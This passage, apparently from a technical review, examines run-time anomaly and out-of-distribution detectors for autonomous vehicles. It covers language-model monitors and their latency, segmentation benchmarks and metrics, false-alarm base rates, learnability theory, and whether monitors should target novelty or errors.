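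Sinha and colleagues set the threshold by scoring each stored scene against all the others and choosing the value that 95 per cent of the scores stay below. In tests on written scenarios, including 840 about a driverless taxi, this check was more accurate than step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4, provided the stored scenes covered enough of the normal concepts. A model with 110 million parameters did about as well as models with 7 billion.

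The two stages differ greatly in speed. Sinha and colleagues timed the components on an embedded computer for robots, with the GPT models running remotely. The last column shows how far a car travels in each of those times at 50 km/h.

| Component | Mean time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.025 s | 0.3 m |
| Small embedding model (MPNet) | 0.028 s | 0.4 m |
| Large embedding model (Mistral) | 0.32 s | 4 m |
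| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 3.1 s | 43 m |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 18.9 s | 262 m |

To allow for the slow model's delay, the controller continuously plans a route to each of several safe places. All these routes share their first $K$ time steps, where $K$ is the longest the slow model may take. When the fast check raises an alarm, the vehicle follows the shared part, usually slowing down, so that it can still reach every safe place when the slow model's answer arrives. In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the place the language model had chosen. A planner that prepared fallback routes but ignored the delay did so in 23 per cent of cases, and one that began planning only after the decision did so in 15 per cent.

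The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, but GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. A car in town would have stopped long before then, and the language model could only decide whether it should drive on. A threshold at 95 per cent flags about one normal scene in twenty, so at the 20 checks per second it can perform, the fast stage would send the slow stage an average of one alarm per second in ordinary traffic. A road vehicle would need a much stricter threshold or a very good second stage. In a test on written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

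### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later work has moved towards real footage and faster models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a hand-picked set of real edge cases and finds that results depend heavily on the wording of the scene description and the choice of model. In one example, three models gave 5, 6 and 10 per cent confidence that there was an anomaly and a fourth gave 90 per cent, so a threshold tuned for one model may not work for another.

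Runwal and colleagues use Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a vision-language model from Nvidia that takes in images directly, without first translating them into text. It runs beside the driving system as an observer, once or twice per second. To save time, they limit its answer to one word, "Anomaly" or "Normal" (or "Unknown" for video). They tested it on video with 224 clips from practice material for the British hazard perception test, which learner drivers have to pass, and gave the model five frames at a time, one per second.

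The 16-bit version of the model flagged 51 of 66 hazardous passages (77 per cent) and 84 of 180 normal ones (47 per cent). Only 38 per cent of its alarms were correct. Each check took 0.49 seconds on a high-end desktop graphics card, compared with about 25 seconds per frame before optimisation. New checks started only every two seconds in this test, so an alarm could arrive as late as 2.5 seconds after a hazard appeared, by which time a car at 50 km/h would have travelled 35 metres.

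Runwal and colleagues also report that 83 per cent of alarms were correct, which would meet their safety goal of 80 per cent. But they measured this on still images of roads, 79 per cent of which showed damage, so a detector that flagged every image would have done almost as well. On video, the model misses both that goal and their target of detecting 90 per cent of hazards. They conclude that it must not be the only safety layer for now.

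The study's most useful finding may be about compression. Engineers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. With a 4-bit format called NF4, the model did as well as the 8-bit version on still images, but on video it missed 59 of 66 hazards, a detection rate of 11 per cent. Its overall accuracy on video still rose from 60 to 69 per cent, because it called nearly everything normal and most passages were normal. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore have chosen the 4-bit version.

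*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots and vehicles that language models control, describes how the time a monitor spends on diagnosis can itself lead to a collision. It points to lighter monitors as a response, including one for robots that gives a warning in under 100 milliseconds. Much of the delay comes from the length of the answer. In *RAD-LAD* (2026), a language-based planner takes 43 milliseconds without text output and 102 milliseconds with ten tokens (words or parts of words), so each token adds about 6 milliseconds. At that rate, an explanation of 200 tokens would take more than a second.

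Driving systems now use language models too, and some divide the work in the same way. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a large model updates its understanding of the scene five times per second while a small one issues driving commands twenty times per second. These systems can explain their decisions in words, so a monitor can check those explanations as well. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents a run-time monitor that compares a model's stated reasoning with the path it plans. If the reasoning mentions stopping for a pedestrian but the path continues at full speed, the mismatch indicates a fault, even if the image looks normal. The study compares this monitor with an autoencoder trained on 125,969 images of normal driving and with a simple rule based on the area the car could reach within two seconds. A consistency check cannot catch the error if the model fails to detect the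 pedestrian, because the reasoning will not mention them and the planned path will not slow for them, so the two will agree.

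## How reliable are run-time detectors when they are tested?

In tests with small obstacles on the road, the best detector of 2026 flags 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels and wrongly flags one normal pixel in 2,500. Scores fall sharply when the test covers the whole street, when the footage comes from another country, or when the detector has to outline complete objects. Even a detector with a good pixel score can raise hundreds of false alarms per hour, because relevant anomalies are rare on real roads.

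### How the tests are built

Each test uses street images in which people have marked the unknown objects pixel by pixel. Researchers train the detector on ordinary scenes, usually from the Cityscapes dataset, and then compare its anomaly scores with the marks.

The oldest test set still in wide use is Lost and Found from 2016, which has 1,203 test frames of small obstacles on the road. The frames come from only 13 scenes, so many look alike. Fishyscapes reuses part of Lost and Found and adds a second set with objects pasted into street images. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, Fishyscapes excludes images in which the anomaly was a bicycle or a child. Both appear in the Cityscapes training data, so they are not anomalies for a network trained on it.

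*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) introduced two tracks with real photographs. On the anomaly track (100 images), any previously unseen object counts as an anomaly, wherever it is in the street. The obstacle track (327 images) covers only the road, where any object counts as an obstacle, whether or not the network was trained on that kind of object. The objects to be detected fill about 14 per cent of pixels on the anomaly track and about 0.1 per cent on the obstacle track.

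These older sets consist mostly of separate images taken in good light. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduces ISSU, a benchmark built from recordings of Indian streets. It has 980 still images and 1,138 labelled frames from 103 video clips, and about a fifth of these pictures show low light. ISSU counts only relevant objects as anomalies, meaning those that lie within two metres of the road and are likely to damage a vehicle or change its path. Researchers can train a detector on ISSU's own training images, or train it on Cityscapes to test how well it performs in a different country.

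Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) added lidar to the camera images in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. Their 72 driving sequences contain anomalies they met in traffic as well as buckets, chairs and surfboards they put on the road. *ClimaOoD* (2025) uses artificial images of unknown objects in bad weather. *OoDIS* (2024) adds outlines of individual objects to the images of Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan.

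### What the scores measure

*Average precision* (AP) measures how well the detector ranks anomalous pixels above normal ones. All test pixels go into one list, with the highest anomaly score at the top. If the $n$ anomalous pixels are at ranks $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_n$, then

$$AP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{j}{r_j}.$$

The fraction $j/r_j$ is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous when the threshold is just low enough to catch the $j$-th anomalous pixel. With two anomalous pixels at ranks 1 and 4, AP is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75, or 75 per cent. A random ranking has an AP close to the share of anomalous pixels, about 14 per cent on the anomaly track and 0.3 per cent on the obstacle track, where only road pixels count. A given AP is therefore much harder to reach on the obstacle track.

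The *false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection*, or FPR95, relates more closely to what an engineer has to decide. It is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set just low enough to flag 95 per cent of the anomalous pixels.

AP and FPR95 can rank the same detectors in opposite orders. In *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026), UNO, a mask-based detector trained on Cityscapes, had the best AP on ISSU's video frames (37.2 per cent) but an FPR95 of 92.4 per cent. Their own detector, SAFe, had a lower AP (28.7 per cent) and a far lower FPR95 (20.4 per cent). UNO ranks most anomalies well but scores a few so low that a threshold that catches 95 per cent of anomalous pixels also flags almost everything else in the image. Laskar and colleagues found the same pattern for UNO and a similar detector, RbA. Both caught 80 per cent of anomalous pixels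 with at most 15 per cent false alarms, but then caught no more until the threshold was much lower.

Object-level measures count each object once, whatever its size. A true object counts as found if the flagged regions overlap it by more than a set amount, and a flagged region that mostly misses the true objects counts as false. With $TP$ objects found, $FN$ missed and $FP$ false regions, the score is

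$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

averaged over several overlap requirements. If a detector finds 7 of 10 objects and adds 5 false regions, $F_1$ is 14/22, or 64 per cent. OoDIS instead uses an average precision over whole objects, for which the detector also has to separate neighbouring anomalies from each other. Its makers argue that planning and object tracking need this separation.

### Scores at launch and in 2026

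The first row of the table comes from a ranking in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025). The launch score for Fishyscapes comes from *Anomaly Detection On Fishyscapes L F*, HyperAI's list of published results. The 2026 scores come from Delić and colleagues, and the rest come from Laskar and colleagues. Where Laskar and colleagues give the best value for each measure, the two values may come from different methods.

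| Benchmark | Earlier score: AP / FPR95 | Later score: AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly (60 images, forerunner of the anomaly track) | 41.8 / 59.7 (a method from 2021) | 95.2 / 2.1 (2025) |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 10.3 / 22.1 (a baseline at launch) | 74.8 / 1.3 (early 2025) |
| ISSU video, road only | 83.1 / 10.1 (launch, 2025) | 87.4 / 4.4 (September 2026) |
| ISSU video, whole street | 45.2 / 24.7 (launch, 2025) | 54.2 / 19.0 (September 2026) |

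Pixel scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan have little room left to improve. In the September 2026 comparison, SAFe leads the obstacle track with an AP of 95.5 and an FPR95 of 0.04, but the best AP on that track was already 95.1 in early 2025. UNO, a method from 2024, leads the anomaly track with an AP of 96.3 and an FPR95 of 2.0. The anomaly track has only 100 images, so a few large objects can account for a difference of a point or two between methods.

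Progress on ISSU is uneven. SAFe improved the video scores, but on the still images, with the whole street counted, it reached 58.8 / 17.7, well behind the 79.2 / 3.0 that older methods had achieved when ISSU launched. The video frames came from different cameras than the training images, so the lower video scores may be due as much to the change of camera as to the video.

Some of the progress since 2021 comes from large pre-trained networks. SAFe takes its features from DINOv3 and its object outlines from SAM3, both trained on huge image collections. These collections probably include many deer, boxes and other objects that Cityscapes lacks. Using such networks is a legitimate way to build a better detector, but a high score is then weaker evidence that the detector can find objects that are also new to the pre-trained networks.

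Detectors score much lower on whole objects than on pixels. SAFe has a pixel AP of about 96 on both tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan, but its object AP on the OoDIS versions of the same data is 41.7 for obstacles and 17.7 for anomalies. The older UGainS scored 27.2 and 11.4. When a 50 per cent overlap counts as a match, SAFe's scores rise to 66.7 and 26.3, so inexact outlines explain part of the gap on the obstacle track. The best $F_1$ scores in early 2025 were 75.0 on the obstacle track and 60.9 on the anomaly track. A newer method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) scored lower, at 70.1 and 48.7. On ISSU's video frames, the best $F_1$ at launch was 31.1 for the road alone and 18.5 for the whole street.

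Size explains much of this gap, because a large object contributes thousands of pixels to a pixel-level score and a small one contributes very few. On ISSU's still images, UNO's $F_1$ was 77.8 for large anomalies and 28.5 for the smallest. PixOOD, which compares small image patches with stored examples, did better on small anomalies (43.6) than on very large ones (20.3). A developer could combine two such detectors, but their false alarms would also add up.

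Anomaly detectors can also be unreliable on lidar data. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists baseline results on STU's validation sequences, where an ensemble had an AP of 6.9 and an FPR95 of 37.3, and Monte Carlo dropout had 0.2 and 79.8. These are general-purpose methods adapted to lidar for STU, so their scores don't show the best that lidar detectors can do.

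### High scores and speed

SAFe, the detector with the best obstacle score, takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and refining the scores with SAM3 accounts for three quarters of that time. A car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in 7.7 seconds, so for now SAFe is only usable offline.

*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster detector that runs all of PixOOD's computation on the graphics processor and uses a smaller feature network. On an embedded computer, the time per frame fell from 240 to 13 milliseconds. With the smaller network, the detector still had an AP of 87.5 and an FPR95 of 1.8 on Lost and Found.

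But the accuracy on Lost and Found was measured at the full width of 2,048 pixels, while the 13 milliseconds apply to images reduced to 640 pixels. The only test of the effect of image size used railway scenes with artificial obstacles. There, shrinking the images from 1,792 to 640 pixels raised FPR95 from 30.1 to 37.4 per cent. With a newer feature network that uses larger patches, AP fell from 56.8 to 10.6 per cent. Detection of small obstacles on a road could suffer in the same way, since they disappear first when an image shrinks.

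### How much of the image counts

Researchers normally score detectors on Lost and Found using only the road region, which leaves out buildings, trees and sky. When de Martino and colleagues counted every pixel, PixOOD's AP fell from 87.5 to 0.2 per cent and its FPR95 rose from 1.8 to 70.5 per cent. Anomalous pixels make up about 0.1 per cent of these images, so an AP of 0.2 per cent is barely better than a random ranking.

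Counting every pixel may slightly understate the detector's performance, since the area beside the road can contain things outside the 19 training classes. But ISSU shows a similar collapse. Laskar and colleagues trained PixOOD on Cityscapes and tested it on ISSU's video frames. It scored 84.3 / 10.8 when only the road and the anomalies were counted, and 4.8 / 80.7 when the whole street was counted.

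The road-only score is a fair measure if the vehicle can reliably tell where the road is, because it can then ignore alarms elsewhere. But doing so relies on the perception system that the detector is supposed to check. If the road outline leaves out the patch where a crate is lying, the vehicle ignores the alarm for the crate. A deer on the verge also goes unnoticed until it steps onto the road.

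SAFe uses a related filter that gives the lowest anomaly score in the image to areas SAM3 identifies as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. On validation images from Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the filter improved AP from 77.2 to 81.3 but worsened FPR95 from 6.7 to 11.0. FPR95 probably rose because SAM3 sometimes includes a small obstacle in the road area, so the filter suppresses a true anomaly.

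### An unknown object in bad weather

An unknown object and a change in the whole image can occur together, for example when a crate lies on a foggy road. Schmidt and colleagues use a separate branch to detect each. One uses the pixel uncertainty of U3HS or Prior2Former to find unknown objects, and the other uses whole-image features to find sensor faults and unfamiliar weather or places.

They show only examples for the object branch alone, such as a frisbee and a bear that both networks detect. They tested the whole-image branch more thoroughly, with Cityscapes as the normal data. The table compares the mixture-model version of this branch with the simpler method of averaging Prior2Former's uncertainty over the image. The separation score, usually called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unusual image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one.

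| Test images | Change from Cityscapes | Whole-image branch: FPR95 / separation | Average uncertainty: FPR95 / separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Driving Dataset | Another country, large change | 0.8 / 99.8 | 94.0 / 70.2 |
| A2D2 | Another set of recordings, smaller change | 0.6 / 99.9 | 100 / 18.5 |
| ACDC | Real fog, rain, snow and night | 0.3 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 44.9 |
| Rainy Cityscapes | Artificial rain | 4.5 / 99.1 | 97.9 / 49.7 |
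| Foggy Cityscapes | Artificial fog | 64.1 / 84.5 | 89.8 / 66.0 |

The whole-image branch is almost perfect whenever the test images come from a different dataset. It does worse when the images are from Cityscapes and only the weather changes, and much worse in fog, where FPR95 was 84.3 per cent at the lightest density, 44.8 at the medium and 7.0 at the densest. This gap between the two kinds of test supports the earlier doubt about taking normal and unusual images from different datasets.

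The sensor-fault tests used white boxes of 20 sizes and random noise at 50 strengths. The branch's ability to separate faulty images from normal ones improved almost steadily as the fault got worse, with rank correlations above 99 per cent between severity and separation.

To test both problems at once, they added artificial fog to Lost and Found and left the obstacle labels unchanged.

| | No fog | Light fog | Medium fog | Dense fog |
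|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, U3HS: AP / FPR95 | 55.8 / 26.1 | 51.7 / 45.4 | 49.6 / 43.8 | 50.1 / 40.8 |
| Obstacles, Prior2Former: AP / FPR95 | 66.6 / 16.8 | 67.6 / 16.0 | 68.2 / 15.3 | 69.6 / 17.6 |
| Fog, whole-image branch: FPR95 / separation | – | 92.3 / 60.5 | 84.6 / 70.3 | 47.8 / 88.2 |

Fog hardly affected Prior2Former, whose AP rose slightly. For U3HS, the lightest fog raised FPR95 from 26.1 to 45.4 per cent, and denser fog made it no worse. But the whole-image branch does little better than chance at detecting the lightest fog. A vehicle with U3HS would therefore get many more false alarms about obstacles without any reliable warning that fog was the cause. The earlier finding that undetected fog does little damage was about how well a network labels familiar objects, but fog too light to be detected reliably can still impair the detection of unfamiliar ones.

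The whole-image branch also did worse on Lost and Found than on Cityscapes with the same three fog densities. In dense fog, its FPR95 was 47.8 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent on Cityscapes. Clear Lost and Found images may already differ somewhat from the Cityscapes images used to train the detector, which would make them harder to distinguish from foggy ones.

Other evidence suggests moderate losses. *ClimaOoD* tested four detectors on unknown objects in artificial street scenes, and all four did worse in bad weather than in clear conditions. The largest drops were in tunnels and at night, where AP fell by 3 to 5 points. For one detector, RPL, the separation score in city streets only fell from 98.1 to 97.8. Both tests use artificial weather, which may not reproduce effects such as spray from other cars, drops on the lens and headlights on a wet road. Their results differ too much to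 support a general allowance for bad weather, so a developer has to measure the loss for each detector.

### Why a pixel rate is not a frame rate

A car reacts to alarms about a frame or an object, but FPR95 is measured over pixels. It can't be converted into a false alarm rate per frame or object unless we know how the false-positive pixels are distributed.

The same false-alarm rate per pixel can produce very different rates per frame. Suppose each frame contains one million normal road pixels and the detector wrongly flags 0.04 per cent of them, an average of 400 per frame. If every frame has one wrongly flagged patch of 20 by 20 pixels, the false-alarm rate per frame is 100 per cent. If 99 of 100 frames have no false alarms and the other has a wrongly flagged patch of 40,000 pixels, the rate per frame is 1 per cent.

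Detection rates have the same problem. A mattress close to the car might cover 95,000 pixels, while 50 stones further away cover 100 pixels each. A detector that finds the mattress but misses every stone has flagged 95 per cent of the anomalous pixels but only one of the 51 objects.

To get a rate per frame, developers have to set a rule, such as raising an alarm when at least 200 connected pixels on the road exceed the threshold, and then count the frames that trigger it. Choosing the threshold is also difficult. *OoDDINO* (2025) says that typical anomaly scores vary between regions of an image, so a single threshold may flag harmless background or miss parts of an object. Its detector therefore uses different thresholds for foreground and background.

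### How many alarms are true?

A detector might catch 95 per cent of the frames that show a relevant anomaly and raise a false alarm on only 1 per cent of the others. At 10 frames per second, it would still raise about 360 false alarms per hour of uneventful driving.

With $p$ as the share of frames that hold a relevant anomaly, $d$ as the detection rate and $f$ as the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are true:

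$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

If one frame in 100,000 contains a relevant anomaly, $p$ is 0.00001. In 100,000 frames, or 2.8 hours of driving, the detector raises on average 0.95 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 is true. This anomaly rate is an assumption, and the real rate depends on the roads and on what counts as relevant. But even if anomalies were ten times as common, only about one alarm in 106 would be true.

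A better detection rate would barely raise the share of alarms that are true. Even if the detector caught every anomaly, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be true. To make half of the alarms true, the developer would have to lower the false-alarm rate to about one frame in 105,000, or one false alarm every three hours, without losing detections.

The ratio is even worse if we count anomalous objects instead of frames. If each object stays in view for three seconds, it appears in 30 frames, so one anomalous frame in 100,000 means one anomalous object every 83 hours. In that time the detector raises about 30,000 false alarms.

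### Requiring several frames in a row

An obvious remedy is to raise the alarm only after, say, three positive frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three false positives in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The vehicle would then have a false alarm about once every 28 hours, and roughly one alarm in four would be for a real anomaly.

But false alarms usually have a cause that lasts, such as a shadow, a patch of new asphalt or a reflection. If a false alarm in one frame has an 80 per cent chance of continuing in the next, the same total number of false frames forms longer episodes, most of which last at least three frames.

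| Per hour of driving | Independent errors | 80 per cent chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| False frames | 360 | 360 |
| Separate episodes | 356 | 72 |
| Episodes of at least three frames | 0.04 | 46 |

The three-frame rule removes nearly all false alarms when errors are independent from frame to frame, as with flickering image noise. When errors persist, as when the detector keeps mistaking a shadow for an object, the rule removes about a third of the false-alarm episodes and leaves about 3,800 false alarms for each real anomaly.

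Misses are correlated as well. If a detector misses a grey crate because its colour resembles the road's, it will probably miss the crate in later frames too, however many it gets. Waiting for three frames instead of one also adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Waiting for ten adds 0.9 seconds, in which the car travels 12.5 metres.

To measure how long false alarms last, developers need long recordings of ordinary driving, which the public benchmarks do not provide. ISSU's 103 clips average 8.5 seconds, about 15 minutes in total, and each begins and ends with an anomaly in view. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm in 83 hours would take about 250 hours of representative driving with no false alarms.

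## Can a run-time detector be guaranteed to catch the unknown?

No run-time detector trained only on normal data can be guaranteed to catch every kind of unknown input. Guarantees are possible for narrower groups of unknowns, such as objects that look clearly different from anything normal, or objects that resemble those in a collection the developer already has. Researchers also disagree on whether a monitor should look for novelty at all, because a perception network can handle a new object well and a familiar one badly.

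### What a guarantee would require

In learning theory, a task is *learnable* if some algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error given enough training data. Ordinary classification can be learnable for any data distribution, as long as training and test data share it. For a detector of unknown objects, the two distributions differ, because it trains on normal data and then receives a mixture of normal and unknown inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study when an algorithm can still succeed on every mixture in a given family.

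Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error rate of detector $h$ on normal inputs and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the share of unknown inputs that it fails to flag. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs is unknown, the total error is

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

For one particular pair of normal and unknown distributions, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable exactly when

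$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Here $\inf$ stands for the lowest error that the available detectors can reach or approach. In words, avoiding errors on normal inputs must not conflict with catching unknown ones.

### Why overlap rules it out

The condition fails when some unknown inputs look the same as normal ones. Suppose 10 per cent of normal inputs are dark shadows on the road, and half of the unknown inputs are scraps of tyre that look exactly like those shadows to the camera. Suppose also that the remaining normal and unknown inputs are easy to tell apart. A detector can either accept all the dark patches or flag them all.

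| Share of unknown inputs | Total error if it accepts dark patches | Total error if it flags them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |

The better choice changes when one input in six is unknown. Each kind of error can be zero on its own, so the condition requires zero total error for every mixture, which neither choice achieves. More training data would not help, because it would contain only shadows and give no information about how common tyre scraps are. A family of distributions that includes every possible pair also includes overlapping pairs, so detection is not learnable on that family for any detector that has a real choice to make.

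Fang and colleagues show that even if no unknown input ever looks exactly like a normal one, detection is not learnable when the detectors have limited capacity and can accept infinitely many different inputs. Capacity here means the VC dimension, which measures how many ways a family of models can divide up the data. Roughly, a finite set of recordings always leaves gaps, and an image that falls into a gap could be either an ordinary street or something new, so the detector has to classify it without evidence.

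For fully connected networks, and for detectors that use softmax or energy scores, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the network may have to be impossibly large. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to the separation score. For a ranking model of capacity $d$ that can put any given input last, learning fails once there are at least $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$ possible inputs. With a capacity of one billion, that limit is below a trillion, while the number of possible colour images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about 15 million digits. This failure does not come from a badly chosen threshold, because the separation score depends only on how the detector ranks the inputs.

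### Where learning is possible

Restricting the unknowns can make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds with enough data if every unknown input lies at least a fixed distance from every normal one, the inputs are bounded, and the normal classes are themselves learnable. An elephant in the lane might meet the distance condition, but a grey crate on grey asphalt probably would not. Fang and colleagues suggest that detection may be unlearnable when unknowns resemble normal data in content or style, but they leave the question open.

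A second positive result applies when the number of normal datasets is finite, as it always is for developers. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each dataset, a single detector can come close to the lowest achievable error on both the normal data and every unknown distribution that might accompany it. Someone must still specify those unknown distributions.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. The negative results apply when a single amount of training data must suffice for all cases. If the amount may vary from case to case, which learning theorists call non-uniform learnability, several of these results become positive. This improves the theory but may not help developers much. If the amount needed depends on unknowns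 that nobody has seen, developers cannot tell whether they have collected enough data.

The theorems concern the worst case over a family of distributions, so they do not contradict the high benchmark scores in the previous section. A detector may well catch nearly every object that falls off lorries in Germany, but no score on one collection of objects can prove that it will catch objects outside that collection.

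### Novelty or error?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that novelty is the wrong target. What endangers people is a wrong output from the perception network, so a monitor should catch wrong outputs. They define the *scope* of a network $f$ as the set of inputs that it handles correctly,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

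where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. A perfect monitor raises an alarm for every input outside this set and for no other. It depends on the network, so a developer who retrains the network also changes what the monitor should flag.

Their illustration uses CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and ships. They brightened the test images in steps and recorded how often a standard network still classified them correctly.

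| Brightness factor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

Whether the images at factor 2 are out-of-distribution is a matter of opinion. A perfect novelty detector that treats them as out-of-distribution rejects four correct predictions for every wrong one, while one that treats them as in-distribution accepts all the predictions, although a fifth are wrong. Either way, the detector accepts the 6.3 per cent of original images that the network gets wrong, because nothing about them is new. On the road, the equivalent of those original images might be a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk, whom the network misses although its training data contain many pedestrians.

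Guérin and colleagues then compared six monitors, including softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, in 54 scenarios that combined two network designs with 27 test sets of new classes, altered images and images manipulated to fool the network. They found that a very good novelty-detection score can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by novelty detection does not show which one is best at catching errors. They also found that a monitor improves if engineers fit it only to the training images that the network classifies correctly. These experiments used small single images, so the size of the effect on street scenes is unknown. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) likewise defines what a detector should flag by reference to the deployed model, whatever made the input unusual.

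In driving, the target should also account for the consequences of an error. A network that labels a sofa as a car has made an error by the definition above, but the vehicle will probably brake for the sofa anyway. If the network labels the sofa as road, the error can cause a crash. A monitor that treats both errors alike will raise some unnecessary alarms.

### Do the usual scores measure novelty at all?

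Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept that detecting new kinds of objects can be worthwhile but argue that the usual methods measure something else. Output scores indicate whether the network is uncertain which known class to choose, and feature distances indicate whether its internal representation of the image is unusual. Training never rewards the network for learning features that separate known objects from unknown ones.

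For example, a network trained to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The task did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network represented dogs much like cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with a score of 53.7, barely better than chance.

A simple classifier trained on the features of both normal and unknown images still could not fully separate difficult unknown images from normal ones. It served as an upper limit for feature-based methods, because a real detector has no unknown images to train on. With features from DINOv2, a very large pre-trained network and a predecessor of the one that the road detector SAFe uses, the classifier's separation score was still more than 5 points short of perfect. The Mahalanobis distance scored lower, partly because it gives weight to features that don't help. Keeping only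 the most useful features raised its score by over 10 points on average, but the features that were best for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others. A developer would have to know the unknown objects in advance to choose the right features.

Output scores had a different weakness. With thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of normal images, the 14 networks accepted more than 60 per cent of unknown images on average. The networks also often gave uncertain outputs for normal photographs that show several objects and so have several correct labels. The scores barely distinguished these photographs from unknown images, with a separation of about 60.

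Li and colleagues also tested the common remedies:

- Training on sample outliers improved detection for most sets of new classes. But it lowered the network's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10 per cent, which for a car could mean recognising fewer pedestrians in bad weather.
- They added an "unknown" class to a network that knew keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the samples. It then caught bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.
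- Methods that measure how unsure the model is of its own parameters, which is what ensembles aim at, became worse at detection as the normal training data grew. More data settle the parameters and so remove the disagreement that these methods rely on.

A more direct approach is to model the distribution of normal data and flag whatever is improbable under it, which is close to how Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case. This can fail because an input that is improbable under normal data is not necessarily more probable under another distribution. In a small example from Li and colleagues, normal inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unknown inputs are numbers scattered around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the normal data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and gets a separation score of about 86. A badly wrong model that places the normal data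 far below 0 flags the larger numbers and scores 92. The correct model does worse because it also flags large negative numbers, which are hardly ever unknown inputs here.

These experiments are good evidence against trusting a score because of its name. They are weaker evidence about road detectors, because most of those use the whole street scene to assess each pixel, and some perform very well on real obstacles. Li and colleagues also find that extensive pre-training on many classes generally improves detection.

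### Why novelty detection is still needed

Guérin and colleagues recommend evaluating error monitors by the errors they catch, because errors in recorded data are easy to count, given labelled images and the network's predictions. For objects that nobody has recorded, there are no images to label, so errors cannot be counted. A developer who has measured that a monitor catches 90 per cent of errors therefore knows this only for inputs like those in the test.

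A novelty detector needs no examples of failure. It relies only on the assumption that the network's test results apply to similar inputs, and it raises an alarm when an input is too different for them to apply. Some alarms will be unnecessary because the network would have processed the input correctly, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

A novelty detector can also be independent of the network it protects. An error monitor that reads the network's features or outputs may fail along with it, and an experiment on aircraft landings shows that this failure can be severe.

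### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates novelty detection from error detection and adds a third task. An *ODD monitor* checks whether the system is within its permitted operating conditions, mostly using fixed rules and sensors other than the camera. An *OOD monitor* checks whether the input resembles the training data, without using the network. An *out-of-model-scope monitor* checks the network's features or outputs for signs of error. Under this scheme, most methods that researchers call OOD detectors, including softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, are out-of-model-scope monitors, because an unusual value inside the network can come from either an unusual input or an error in processing an ordinary one.

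The three types correspond to three kinds of gap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples for a car that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but appears too rarely in the training data. A third sign may be well represented in the data, but the network may still have failed to learn it.

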